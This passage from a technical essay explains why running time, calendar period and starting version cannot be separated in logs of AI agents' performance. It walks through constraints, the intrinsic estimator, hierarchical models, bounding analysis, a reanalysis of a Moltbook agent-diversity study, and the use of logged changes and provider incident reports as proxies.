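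A small mistake in such an assumption adds up over time. Suppose that a July promotion added half an error per 100, but the analyst assumed that June and July were the same. All three slopes are then wrong by half an error per 100 each month, and after a year the estimated effect of running time is wrong by 6 errors per 100. Fosse and Winship quote Willard Rodgers's 1982 warning that an equality constraint seems trivial but is "exquisitely precise".

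Grouping dates has a similar effect. *Blame it on my youth* (2023), a study of attitudes toward immigration, combined birth years into five-year cohorts so that the model would be "no longer perfectly collinear". The model can then be estimated, but only because it assumes everyone born in the same five years has the same cohort effect. If the retailer groups its agents by starting quarter and leaves the other two variables in months, the regression compares April agents with June agents as if their versions were equivalent. On data with the trends in the table, the only perfect fit then has γ = 0, which is the mixed causes explanation. Grouping calendar dates instead would lead to the stale notes explanation, and grouping running time would lead to the harder environment explanation. Analysts often choose these groupings to make a chart easier to read.

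### The intrinsic estimator

In the 2000s many sociologists and demographers adopted the intrinsic estimator, which seemed to need no such choice. It also gives each age, period and cohort its own coefficient. It picks the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, out of all the sets that fit the data equally well. *The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (Yang, Schulhofer-Wohl and colleagues, 2008) sets out the method's statistical properties and supports it with a simulation and an empirical example. *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2018) describes the solutions geometrically as a line, on which the estimator selects the point closest to zero.

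Choosing the closest point is also an assumption about the slopes. Te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends*, write it out for data with three ages, three periods and five cohorts. If all the trends are straight lines, their formula reduces to

$$\alpha - \pi + 6\gamma = 0$$

Together with the retailer's two sums, this gives α = 1.88, π = 1.12 and γ = −0.12. The 6 in the equation depends only on how many ages, periods and cohorts the data contain. If the retailer tested agents over the same three months of running time but on 12 monthly dates instead of three, the same calculation would give α = 2.37, π = 0.63 and γ = 0.37. Later versions would then appear to be getting worse instead of slightly better, even though the underlying trends are the same.

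Liying Luo's critique, *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013), centers on this dependence on the number of categories. She concluded that researchers should not use the method to estimate age, period and cohort effects, because nobody can check its hidden assumption in practice. Luo, Hodges and colleagues showed in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (2014) that the results also depend on how the analyst codes the categories as variables. Fosse and Winship know of no social, biological or cultural theory that predicts slopes that satisfy such a rule.

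Yang and Land (2013), in *Misunderstandings, Mischaracterizations, and the Problematic Choice of a Specific Instance*, replied that Luo had misread them. They said they had never called the estimator a "holy grail" or a "magic bullet", and had been clear about when to fit a model with all three factors. They added that those limits apply to every method that estimates all three. In a book published the same year, they wrote that the estimator's objective is "not to estimate the unidentifiable regression coefficient vector" (quoted by Fosse and Winship). On this view, the estimator gives a well-defined summary of the data but is not meant to recover the true α, π and γ.

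This defense is consistent, but it means that the retailer can't use the intrinsic estimator to decide whether to reset its agents, because that decision depends on the true α. For the same reason, the word "unbiased", which is often used to describe the method, is misleading. Fosse and Winship explain that it means the average of the estimates over many samples equals the value that the same estimator would give for the whole population. If that value is 1.88 and the true value is 3, the estimator can be unbiased in this sense and still be wrong by more than a point a month.

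Testing whether a full model is needed doesn't separate the three slopes either. *Fitting Age-Period-Cohort Models Using the Intrinsic Estimator* (Masters, Powers and colleagues, 2016), a reply to te Grotenhuis and colleagues, discusses fitting full models to data that a simpler model would describe. For the retailer's table, a test of fit would show that two of the three variables are enough, but any two fit equally well.

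Applied researchers have not always followed the defenders' interpretation. A Chinese study of heart disease, *Spatial-temporal characteristics and prediction of ischemic heart disease burden* (2025), describes the estimates as unique and unbiased without outside assumptions. *Trends in incidence and mortality of lung cancer and age-period-cohort model analysis* (2026) uses the method to "solve" the linear dependency. An analyst of agent logs who adopts the method from a recent medical paper may well repeat this mistake.

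### Random effects and shrinkage

Hierarchical models are another popular approach, and software engineers may well use them without having heard of the age-period-cohort problem. The analyst gives age an ordinary coefficient, usually with a squared term, and treats the period and cohort effects as random draws from a bell curve centered on zero. For agents, running time would get the ordinary coefficient, and dates and start groups would get the random effects. The software fits the model without a warning. According to Bell and Jones (2017), in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model*, Yang and Land wrote in their book that treating age, period and cohort differently "completely avoids" the identification problem.

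In *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, Luo and Hodges (2019) prove that in the simpler case, where only the start groups are random, the estimated slope of the random effect is exactly zero. The fitting procedure penalizes every random effect that differs from zero. If the start groups follow a trend, the procedure can avoid the penalty by moving that trend into running time and the calendar, which are not penalized. This leaves every prediction the same, so the procedure always does it. A retailer who fits this model to the table therefore gets γ = 0 and mixed causes, whatever the true trends are.

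With two random effects, where the software assigns an effect's slope depends on how strongly that effect curves, although the amount of curvature gives no information about the slope. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which only cohort affected the outcome, keeping the slope of its effect the same and varying the curvature. When the effect was perfectly straight, the software wrongly assigned the slope to age and period in all 100 datasets. When it curved strongly, the software correctly assigned the slope to cohort in all 100. In between, the results were erratic, and more curvature did not always improve them.

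They found the same instability in real answers to the General Social Survey, which has surveyed Americans since the 1970s. They fitted six versions of the model to 54,674 people's answers about happiness, changing only which effects were random. When cohort was random, happiness rose until about age 30, stayed level until about 55 and then rose again. When cohort was fixed, happiness rose and then fell with age, and younger cohorts were less happy than older ones.

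The ranges of birth years and survey years in a dataset can also affect which trend a model finds. Bell and Jones simulated 20,000 observations in two ways from one process, which had a period trend and no cohort trend. In one dataset, people aged 20 to 60 took part in surveys between 1990 and 2010, so birth years covered a wider range than survey years. In the other, researchers followed people born between 1930 and 1965 from age 20 to 60, so survey years covered the wider range. The model recovered the period trend from the first dataset but found a nonexistent cohort trend in the second, even though Bell and Jones had given it the true values as a starting point.

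They trace the difference to the same penalty. A slope of 1 over 95 years reaches much more extreme values than a slope of 1 over 26 years, so the penalty is smaller when the model assigns a trend to whichever random effect covers the shorter range. For agents, this means that the launch schedule may determine the conclusion. If a retailer launches agents over three months and follows them for a year, the start dates cover a shorter range than the calendar dates, so the model will tend to attribute a trend to the starting version. If the retailer instead studies two months of records from agents launched over the past two years, the model will tend to attribute the same trend to the environment.

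Bell and Jones also tested the hierarchical model on real data, because its defenders had objected that simulated data are artificial and that exactly straight trends don't occur in real life. They used the American health survey from the defenders' own study of obesity. With the full data, they reproduced the published result, a rising period trend with almost no cohort trend. When they restricted the sample to people born within a single ten-year span, the model instead found a rising cohort trend and no period trend. The restricted sample was part of the full data, so it is hard to see how a real social process could explain the reversal. The defenders' other arguments don't address the problem. For example, checking that the data contain curvature in all three effects doesn't show which effect a linear trend belongs to, because an effect can have both curvature and a linear trend.

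Bayesian methods do something similar with prior distributions, which express what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The priors usually shrink the estimates toward zero or toward one another. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* (Matsumoto, 2025) compared three kinds. The random-effects model uses a separate spread for each factor. Ridge regression uses the same spread for all three and gives results similar to the intrinsic estimator's. A random-walk prior pulls each period's effect toward that of the period before, and does the same for ages and cohorts. Matsumoto tested them on 13 combinations of rising, falling and absent trends. The random-effects and ridge models each came close to the truth in 4 cases, and the random walk in 10. The failures all involved a cohort trend, which the methods usually flattened to nearly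 zero. All three failed when the true trends canceled, as in Gelman's example.

The random walk's advantage depended on how Matsumoto generated the data. When slopes and curvature varied independently, none of the three methods could recover the true trends. When he made straight trends rare, the random walk's typical error was about half that of the other two. The random walk therefore suits data in which trends are usually curved. That may not describe agents very well, since notes can accumulate at a constant rate for months, and customers' requests can become harder just as steadily.

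None of this makes priors or constraints illegitimate. Gelman is open to methods that rule out implausible combinations of trends, though he would rather have a framework for imposing sensible constraints than one automatic procedure. Bell and Jones are willing to keep the hierarchical model if researchers add constraints that they can defend and state openly. The retailer might know, for instance, that its refund rules and order system barely changed between June and September. It could then argue for a value of π near zero, and a reader could disagree with the argument. If the same value comes from a penalty term, there is nothing to argue with. (An analyst who can defend only a range for π can still use it to set limits on the other two slopes.)

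### The same gap in event studies

Economists have run into the same problem with event studies, which look at something that happens to different people or firms at different times. The standard regression, written for agents, is

$$Y_{it} = \lambda_i + \delta_t + \sum_{h \neq -1} \tau_h\,\mathbf{1}[t - E_i = h] + \varepsilon_{it}$$

In this equation, $\lambda_i$ is a constant for each agent $i$, $\delta_t$ is a constant for each date $t$, $E_i$ is the date of the event, and $\tau_h$ is the effect $h$ months after the event, relative to the month just before it. Someone might try to estimate the effect of running time by using the launch as the event and the first month as the baseline. Then $t - E_i$ is the agent's running time, $\delta_t$ adjusts for everything that happened on each date, and $\lambda_i$ adjusts for every fixed difference between agents, including their start dates, so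 the model again contains all three variables.

Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, prove that the path of effects is not identified if every unit eventually experiences the event. For any number κ, replacing each $\tau_h$ with $\tau_h + \kappa(h + 1)$ fits the data equally well once the other constants are adjusted. Their κ plays the same role as $v$. They illustrate the result with two units, one treated in period 2 and the other in period 4, whose outcomes rise along parallel straight lines. A common trend could raise both outcomes while the treatment has no effect. However, each unit's outcome also equals the number of periods since its treatment (negative beforehand), so the treatment and the anticipation of it could explain the outcomes entirely.

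Statistical packages may handle this by dropping an arbitrary constant, which gives the estimated path of effects an arbitrary tilt. In data on household spending after American tax rebates, Borusyak and colleagues found that the estimated path was very sensitive to which coefficients they left out.

Their solution is to state and impose two assumptions: all units would have followed parallel trends without the event, and the event has no effect before it happens. This can work for a change made while an agent is running. Suppose the retailer adds a long-term memory to agents already in use, on a different date for each agent. The months before the change show how error rates were changing without the memory. If the agents were all getting worse at the same steady rate, the constants for agents and dates absorb that trend, even though nobody can tell whether it came from running time or the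 calendar. The main danger is that the retailer adds the memory first to the agents that were deteriorating fastest. When the event is the launch itself, there are no earlier months to use because an agent has no error rate before it starts.

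## Setting limits on each effect from existing logs

An operator who has only logs can't calculate the three slopes, but can often rule out many of their possible values. If the retailer can defend a range for one slope, it can use the two sums it has already estimated to set limits on the other two slopes. Fosse and Winship developed this idea into a procedure called bounding analysis. It resembles the economist Charles Manski's work on partial identification, the study of how far weak assumptions can narrow an answer that data alone leave open. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* recommends the procedure to psychologists because readers can see which assumptions produced the result.

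### The procedure on the retailer's log

In the retailer's table, α + π = 3 and π + γ = 1. The retailer can therefore write the other two slopes in terms of α:

$$\pi = 3 - \alpha, \qquad \gamma = \alpha - 2$$

The sets of slopes that satisfy these equations make up what is known as the solution line.

An assumption can rule out part of the line. Suppose the retailer is confident that newer versions are no worse than older ones, so that γ is zero or negative. Then α is at most 2 and π is at least 1. At least a third of each agent's monthly rise in errors comes from the environment, and a reset can't bring the June agent below 7 errors per 100 in September. The retailer can conclude this without assuming the size of any slope. But α still has no lower limit, because the notes might be helping a great deal while the environment gets harder even faster. If the retailer also assumes that running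 longer does not make agents better, α can't be below zero.

| Assumption | α | π | γ | June agent in September after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer versions are no worse | at most 2 | at least 1 | at most 0 | at least 7 |
| Newer versions are no worse, and running does not help | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 7 to 13 |
| The environment got no easier, and running does not help | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | −2 to 1 | 4 to 13 |
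| The environment added between 0 and 0.5 errors a month | 2.5 to 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 4 to 5.5 |

Some pairs of assumptions limit α on only one side. If the retailer assumes that α and γ are both at least zero, it gets two lower limits on α and no upper limit, because the two slopes rise together. Other pairs can't both hold. If the environment barely changed, each month's version must be at least half an error worse than the last, so the retailer can't also assume that newer versions were no worse.

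Fosse and Winship applied the procedure to homicide arrests among American men from 1980 to 2012. They first assumed that arrest rates rise with age until the early twenties and then fall, as criminologists widely believe. This limited the cohort slope to between about −1.5 and 1.4 on their scale. They then assumed that the spread of crack cocaine had kept rates from falling steadily between the early 1980s and the early 1990s. This narrowed the range to between −1.5 and −0.7, and they concluded that homicide had fallen mainly because later generations were less violent. That conclusion depends on the assumption about crack, and a reader who doubts the assumption can use the wider range instead.

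### Using the shape of an effect

Curvature can make an assumption about a slope more informative, even though it can't determine the slope. In the earlier example, errors rise by 3 points a month for four months and by 1 point a month after that, because the monthly effect of running time drops by 2 points. If running never makes an agent better, the later effect is at least zero, so the earlier effect is at least 2 points a month. Running then accounts for at least 8 of the 12 points added in the first four months.

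Fosse and Winship give a general formula. Let $\tilde\alpha_i$ be the amount by which the running-time effect in month $i$ departs from a straight line. If these departures fall at any point, the whole effect never decreases as long as

$$\alpha \geq -\min_i\left(\tilde\alpha_{i+1} - \tilde\alpha_i\right)$$

In words, the slope has to be large enough to offset the steepest fall.

The assumption needs support from outside the log. For example, it would have been false for the coding agents that managed their own memory, because their accuracy rose before it fell.

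Another assumption about shape gives an exact answer. If the agents' notes reach their size limit after four months, the retailer might assume that running time has no further effect. The remaining rise of 1 point a month then comes from the calendar, so π is 1 and the earlier effect of running time was 2. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, analyzes this kind of plateau in surveys that question the same people repeatedly. Answering can change people's later answers, and the number of rounds they have answered corresponds to running time. Okubo proves that a plateau can determine the slope, but that the plateau can't be confirmed from the data, because an effect that kept growing at a steady rate would pass the same checks.

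### Changing the assumptions

The last step is to vary each assumption until the conclusion reverses. Okubo recommends reporting the point at which this happens, called the breakdown value. Suppose the retailer assumes only that successive monthly versions differ by at most $M$ errors per 100, in either direction. Then α lies between 2 − $M$ and 2 + $M$, which is above zero for any $M$ below 2, so the breakdown value is 2. The retailer can report that running longer makes its agents worse unless each version makes at least 2 fewer errors per 100 than the one before. People who know the versions can judge whether that is likely.

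The log can show that a value of $M$ is too small. If the August agent's whole row were 4 points higher than expected, the step from July's version to August's would differ from the step from August's to September's by 8 points. No $M$ below 4 allows for both steps. However, Okubo shows that assuming versions change smoothly leaves every value of α possible, because a straight trend is smooth however steep it is.

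The launch schedule also affects what the retailer can learn. If it launches agents every three months but tests them monthly, Okubo's limits apply only at running times of three, six, nine months and so on. Any two agents tested on the same date differ in running time by a multiple of three months, so a three-month cycle of memory clean-ups would look the same as a quarterly cycle in customers' requests. Monthly launches, followed for long enough, remove this ambiguity. Fosse and Winship warn that uneven intervals between observations can also create false cycles. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026), which used their software to check the results of a hierarchical model, kept only survey years two years apart.

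### How the Moltbook study measured change

Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post and comment while human users configure and steer them. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* combines three collections of its records, containing about 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents between January 27 and June 15, 2026. The researchers kept 30,076 agents that had written at least ten posts or comments on a regular schedule. Only 7,646 of these were active in more than one calendar week, so the evidence about change over time comes from about a quarter of them.

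To measure how varied an agent's writing was, the researchers converted each text into a vector of length 1, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If an agent wrote $n$ texts in a week and their average vector has length $R$, its diversity that week is

$$D = 1 - \frac{nR^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

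This measure is the average distance between all pairs of the agent's texts. It is 0 if the texts are identical. Two unrelated posts by different people on Reddit are about 0.89 apart. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents averaged 0.49.

The researchers estimated the weekly change with two regressions. The within-agent regression gives each agent its own constant, so it compares each agent with itself in different weeks. The within-week regression gives each calendar week its own constant, so it compares agents of different ages in the same week. As with the retailer's log, the first estimates α + π and the second estimates α − γ, so neither isolates α.

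The table gives the slopes in thousandths per week, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The eight-week agents are also in the four-week group. The third row covers agents with at least four usable weeks and excludes data from April 8 on, when the records became less complete.

| Measure | Agents | Within-agent (α + π) | Within-week (α − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | First 4 weeks, 1,793 agents | −13.0 (−15.1 to −10.8) | −10.0 (−13.0 to −7.0) |
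| Diversity | First 8 weeks, 520 agents | −5.2 (−6.7 to −3.6) | −14.6 (−19.1 to −10.2) |
| Diversity | Before April 8, 2,438 agents | −10.6 (−11.9 to −9.3) | −9.7 (−13.0 to −6.4) |
| Distance from human writing | First 4 weeks | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.5) | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.5) |
| Distance from human writing | First 8 weeks | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.6) | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.1) |

These are averages, and not every agent followed them. Diversity fell in 65% of the 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks.

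In the four-week group, the two diversity slopes are similar. The researchers argue that when the two slopes agree in sign and size, neither calendar changes nor differences between start groups can explain the pattern. They conclude that aging makes agents' writing less varied.

### What agreement between the regressions means

The researchers did not carry out a bounding analysis, but their slopes are enough for one. (The calculations that follow apply Fosse and Winship's formulas to the published slopes and do not appear in the study.) For diversity in the four-week group,

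$$\pi = -13 - \alpha, \qquad \gamma = \alpha + 10$$

If neither π nor γ is positive, α lies between −13 and −10, and agents lose diversity as they run. But α = 0, π = −13 and γ = +10 fit the slopes equally well, and in that case running has no effect. Every agent on the platform loses 13 thousandths a week, whatever its age, and each week's new agents are inherently 10 thousandths more varied than those of the week before. An agent followed over time therefore declines by 13 thousandths a week. In any given week, an agent that started one week earlier than another scores 10 thousandths lower because its start group is less varied.

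The agreement between the two slopes therefore shows only that π + γ is close to zero; their difference gives π + γ = −3. The researchers' conclusion requires both effects to be small, but they could also be large with opposite signs. In general, α lies between the two slopes if π and γ have the same sign, and outside that range if their signs differ.

For the same reason, a narrow range can give a false impression of precision. In the group restricted to weeks before April 8, assuming that neither π nor γ is positive puts α between −10.6 and −9.7, a range less than 1 thousandth wide. But π and γ add up to nearly zero in this group, so assuming that neither is positive amounts to assuming that both are nearly zero, and most of the precision comes from that assumption.

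Fosse and Winship warn that limits calculated without sampling error are too narrow, and they recommend bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data. For agents observed over several weeks, an analyst should resample whole agents. As a rough guide to the uncertainty, the outer ends of the confidence intervals put α in the four-week group between −15.1 and −7.0 if neither π nor γ is positive. Without that restriction, they put π + γ between about −8 and +2.

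### How likely the effects are to cancel

The regressions can't show whether large effects are canceling on Moltbook. Gelman's objection to his own political example applies here too, since two separate causes would have to produce almost exactly what one cause would. If the calendar lowers diversity by $c$ a week and a later start raises it by $c$ a week, the total is

$$-c \times \text{date} + c \times \text{start date} = -c \times \text{running time}$$

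A single effect of running time is a simpler explanation, and the alternative also requires large changes. If γ were +10, agents started ten weeks apart would differ by 0.10 in diversity for reasons unrelated to running time or date. That difference is a third of the gap between Moltbook agents and Reddit users.

The researchers found no decline among Reddit authors over the same period. This makes a general change in online writing an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out changes specific to Moltbook. Users may have moved their agents to different models, or the posts that agents read and answer may have become more repetitive. In the four-week group, the researchers' conclusion about aging holds if such changes lower diversity by less than 0.013 a week.

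For some operators, the release rule causes the cancellation. Suppose the retailer's work gets harder by one error per 100 every month, and the retailer releases a new version only if it makes about 4 errors per 100 on current requests. The harder work makes π equal 1, and the release rule makes γ equal −1 because every start group begins at about 4 errors. Both regressions would show errors rising by one a month with running time, even if running had no effect. Agreement between the two regressions is therefore not evidence of aging for an operator with this kind of release standard. The study describes no such standard for varied writing on Moltbook, so cancellation is harder to believe there.

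The early decline that the start groups shared could come from running time or from a steady calendar decline, which would also lower every group on every date. A bend at the same running time in each group would be better evidence of a running-time effect. If an older group's decline leveled off while a newer group was still falling quickly on the same dates, the effect of running time would have to be curved. An analyst could then assume that running never makes an agent more varied and use the size of the bend to set a minimum for the early loss of variety, as in the retailer's example.

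The shared rise after April 8 may come from the change in data coverage. Until that date, the records contained every post the platform had counted. From then until early June, they contained only 59% of them, because the weekly collection had stopped and a later collection could recover only posts that were still online. If most of the deleted posts were repetitive, the remaining ones would look more varied even without any change in the agents.

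### When the regressions disagree

Among the 520 agents followed for eight weeks, the slopes are −5.2 and −14.6. The researchers count these as agreeing because both are negative, but their own rule requires the slopes to agree in size, and one is almost three times the other.

Here π + γ is +9.4, so π and γ can't both be zero or negative. That would require α to be both at least −5.2 and at most −14.6. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because π + γ is still +3.5 at the least favorable ends of the confidence intervals. The assumption that gave the narrow range for the four-week group is therefore inconsistent with the slopes for the eight-week group.

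The data still fit other assumptions. If neither π nor γ is negative, α lies between −14.6 and −5.2, so running longer reduces diversity. If the calendar effect lowers diversity and a later start raises it, α can be any value above −5.2, including zero. The conclusion that running longer reduces diversity now fails if the calendar effect lowers diversity by at least 5.2 thousandths a week. In the four-week group, that threshold was 13 thousandths a week.

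The +9.4 figure may not be a good estimate of π + γ, though. Subtracting one slope from the other gives exactly π + γ only if all three effects are linear and the same for every agent. Otherwise, the two regressions average over different parts of the curves. The within-agent regression weights all 520 agents equally, while the within-week regression gives the most weight to weeks when many agents of very different ages were active. A loss that is steep at first and then levels off could produce two different slopes even if π and γ were both zero.

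The April change in coverage may also have contributed, since about 7% of the eight-week group's observations come after it, and agents that last eight weeks may differ from those that stop earlier. Fosse and Winship estimate both sums from a single model that allows for curvature in all three effects, which avoids subtracting slopes with different weights. A reanalysis of the Moltbook data should do the same before setting limits on α.

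### Distance from human writing

The researchers reach the opposite conclusion about distance from human writing, attributing its rise to the calendar rather than to aging. They measured how far each agent's texts were from the five nearest Reddit authors in a sample from the same month. In the four-week group, this distance rose by 0.0009 a week within agents, but older and younger agents hardly differed in the same week.

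The same calculation gives π = 0.9 − α and γ = α + 0.4. If the start date has no effect (γ = 0), α is −0.4 and π is 1.3, which supports their conclusion. But if the calendar has no effect (π = 0), α is 0.9 and γ is 1.3. In that case, agents move away from human writing as they run, and newer agents start farther from it. Older and newer agents look similar on any given date because the older ones have been moving away for longer and the newer ones started farther away.

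If π and γ do not have opposite signs, α lies between −0.4 and 0.9, so the direction of the effect is unknown. For the eight-week group, the same assumption gives a range from 0 to 2.1. Accounting for the confidence intervals widens both ranges.

Here too, the researchers' explanation is the simpler one, because equal trends in running time and start date add up to a trend in the calendar date. A calendar trend also has a likely cause. The researchers compared the agents with a new sample of Reddit writing each month, so part of the rise may come from changes in the samples. Rescoring all the agents' texts against one month's sample would remove that part and show how much of the rise came from the agents' own writing.

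## Replacing dates with the changes they stand for

Dates only stand for the causes that change with them, so an analyst who has logged those causes can put them into the regression instead. For example, the retailer could replace the calendar date with a variable that records whether its order system had switched to the new date format, which it did on November 12. Since this variable isn't an exact linear function of running time and start date, the age-period-cohort identity no longer prevents the regression from giving a single answer.

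Social scientists call this the proxy variables approach. The economists James Heckman and Richard Robb helped develop it in 1985. Fosse and Winship describe an early example, a 1977 study of women's employment in which Farkas replaced the calendar year with the unemployment rate but kept age and birth cohort. Other researchers have replaced birth cohort with the cohort's size, lead exposure or smoking habits.

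Replacing a date with a measured cause requires the strong assumption that the cause captures every way the date affects the outcome. Farkas, for example, had to assume that the calendar year affected women's employment only through the unemployment rate. Fosse and Winship add a second assumption, that neither age nor cohort influences the proxy, which an analyst can check directly. The first assumption is only partly testable. If the calendar effect still has bends after the proxy is added to the model, the proxy has missed something. But this test can't detect a missing cause that grows at a steady rate, because such a cause leaves no bend.

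For agents, the starting version can replace the start date, logged changes can replace the calendar period, and measures of the stored state can replace running time. Only one of these replacements has to be complete to separate the three effects.

### Starting version for start date

In the retailer's original table, every agent got worse by 3 points a month, and each new agent started out 1 point worse than the last. Suppose the June, July and August agents began on the same version, and a new version arrived only in September. If the start date matters only through the version, the June and July agents were identical at launch. The June agent made 4 errors per 100 in its first month and the July agent made 5, so the extra error came from the calendar. That gives π = 1 and α = 3 − 1 = 2. Three months of calendar change would raise the old version's first-month errors from 4 to 7 per 100.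 The September agent also made 7, so the new version is neither better nor worse.

However, agents started later may also have more experienced users, or better prompts because their operator has learned from earlier agents. If these advantages gave each start group one fewer error than the group before it, the same table would mean that each calendar month adds two errors and each month of running time only one. Resetting the June agent in September would then remove three errors instead of six.

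Prompts are easier to handle because they are part of the starting version. But if the retailer edits the prompt before every launch, each start group has its own version, so the effects of version and start date can't be separated. The retailer then has to describe versions by their parts, such as the model, the tools and the main prompt revisions, and assume that the effects of these parts add together.

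Users' experience isn't part of the version. To check whether it matters, the retailer can look only at customers who have never used one of its agents. If the July agent made 1 more error than the June agent among these customers too, growing experience probably isn't hiding a larger calendar effect.

### Logged changes for calendar period

A measured cause is most useful when it changes unevenly. In this new example, the retailer has logged each agent's errors per 100 conversations and the percentage of conversations about refunds.

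| | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests (%) | 30 | 32 | 40 | 42 |
| June agent's errors | 4 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 13 |
| July agent's errors | | 4.5 | 8.5 | 11 |
| August agent's errors | | | 6.5 | 9 |
| September agent's errors | | | | 7 |

Between July and August, refund requests rose by 8 percentage points and each of the two agents then in service made 4 more errors. In each of the other months, refund requests rose by 2 points and agents made 2.5 more errors. The 6 additional points came with 1.5 additional errors, or a quarter of an error per point. At that rate, the rise in refund requests accounts for half an error in an ordinary month, and running time accounts for the other 2. Refund requests also account for the whole difference between newly launched agents, so the versions are equally good.

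The calculation works because refund requests jumped in August. If they had risen by 4 points every month, they would have moved in step with the date, and the retailer still could not have separated the effects of running time, calendar period and starting version. Fosse and Winship warn that any proxy that follows a straight line has the same problem.

The table can't rule out a steady change that the retailer failed to log. If customers' questions also became harder, adding half an error a month, running time would add only 1.5 errors a month, and each version would make half an error fewer than the last. The refund percentage would fit just as well.

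The retailer also has to check that its agents don't influence the proxy. When an agent mishandles orders, its errors cause refund requests rather than result from them. If the retailer assigns customers to agents at random, it can compare the percentage of refund requests between old and new agents on the same day. A higher percentage among the old agents would be a warning sign.

### Faults under an unchanged model name

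Changes made by a model's provider are harder to log, because the provider may not know about them either. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers although the model names had not changed. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs on September 9 and added another affected model three days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the full postmortem of September 17, which described three bugs. A retailer that copied the first notice into its change log would have had an incomplete record. An earlier fault had also affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to Willison (2025).

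OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several small causes rather than a single large one. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that sometimes made the agent switch languages mid-sentence.

Later notices vary in how much they explain. Anthropic's account of the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code gives causes and end dates. The notice reproduced in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) describes incomplete or malformed answers for some customers. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) lists only the affected services.

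| Dates | Model or product | Cause | Who was affected | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 5–Sep 4, 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on Aug 31 | Anthropic; InfoQ |
| Aug 25–Sep 2, 2025 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until Aug 28 | Wrong settings on servers using Google's TPU chips | Share not given | InfoQ |
| Late Aug–early Sep 2025 | Haiku 3.5 | Compiler bug on TPU servers | Share not given; almost two weeks | InfoQ |
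| Found Oct 2025 | Codex | Bug in how the software restricted the model's output | Under 0.25% of sessions | Tibo |
| Mar 4–Apr 7, 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | Lower default reasoning | Users who kept the default, which most did | Anthropic |
| Mar 26–Apr 10, 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | Old reasoning cleared on every turn | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Anthropic |
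| Apr 16–20, 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 | Instruction to keep answers short | Share not given; 3% lower on one test for both Opus models | Anthropic |
| Aug 14, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not given | Some customers, for about 10.5 hours | IsDown |
| From Oct 27, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | Users of three programming interfaces | OpenAI |

The share of traffic affected limits how much a fault can explain. A bug that affects under 0.25% of sessions can add at most 0.25 errors per 100 sessions, even if every affected session fails, so it couldn't explain a rise from 4 errors per 100 sessions to 7. A fault that affects 16% of requests could explain a rise of that size, but it may still be hard to see in an average. If it doubled the error rate in the affected requests from 5 to 10 per 100, the overall rate would rise only to 5.8.

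Faults that affect only some agents are more useful, because the others provide a comparison. The March 26 bug affected Claude Code and Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not programs that called the models directly. Imagine that the retailer had some agents of each kind, with these invented error rates:

| Agents | Before March 26 | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with the SDK | 5 | 9 | +4 |
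| Calling the model directly | 6 | 7 | +1 |

Both groups ran for one more week over the same dates, so they share any steady effect of running time or the calendar. If their error rates would have risen equally without the bug, the bug added 3 errors per 100 among the SDK agents. The lower reasoning default from March 4 applied at both measurements, so it doesn't affect the result as long as its effect stayed constant.

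This comparison measures the effect of the bug, not α. The retailer can use it to remove the bug's effect from the SDK agents' records and avoid mistaking that effect for aging. If the SDK agents are still a point worse than predicted from the comparison after the repair on April 10, they may still be using bad notes they wrote during the fault. A temporary calendar effect would then have become part of their stored state, and a reset could help.

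The comparison is less reliable when an agent's own behavior determines whether the fault affects it. Sessions with pauses of over an hour may involve longer or harder projects than other sessions, so the retailer should check that error rates in the two groups rose and fell together before the fault.

Account activity can cause a more serious version of this problem. In August 2026, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5.5 mini was answering when they had selected GPT-5.6. One user in the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026) posted a request record from August 23 that listed the larger model as the one requested and the smaller as the one used. A reply in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), apparently from OpenAI staff, said that account activity could temporarily limit access to some models. If such a limit caused the switch, comparing affected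 and unaffected accounts would mix the effect of the smaller model with the effect of differences in how people used their accounts.

Providers can often make better comparisons than their customers can because they know which machine served each request. The Codex team upgraded its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware. It also related hourly user retention to the model, software build, operating system, time of day, hardware and subscription plan, in effect replacing dates with measured causes. Because retention is only an indirect sign of quality, the team also tested each type of hardware and confirmed that some older machines performed slightly worse.

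### Rival releases for calendar weeks

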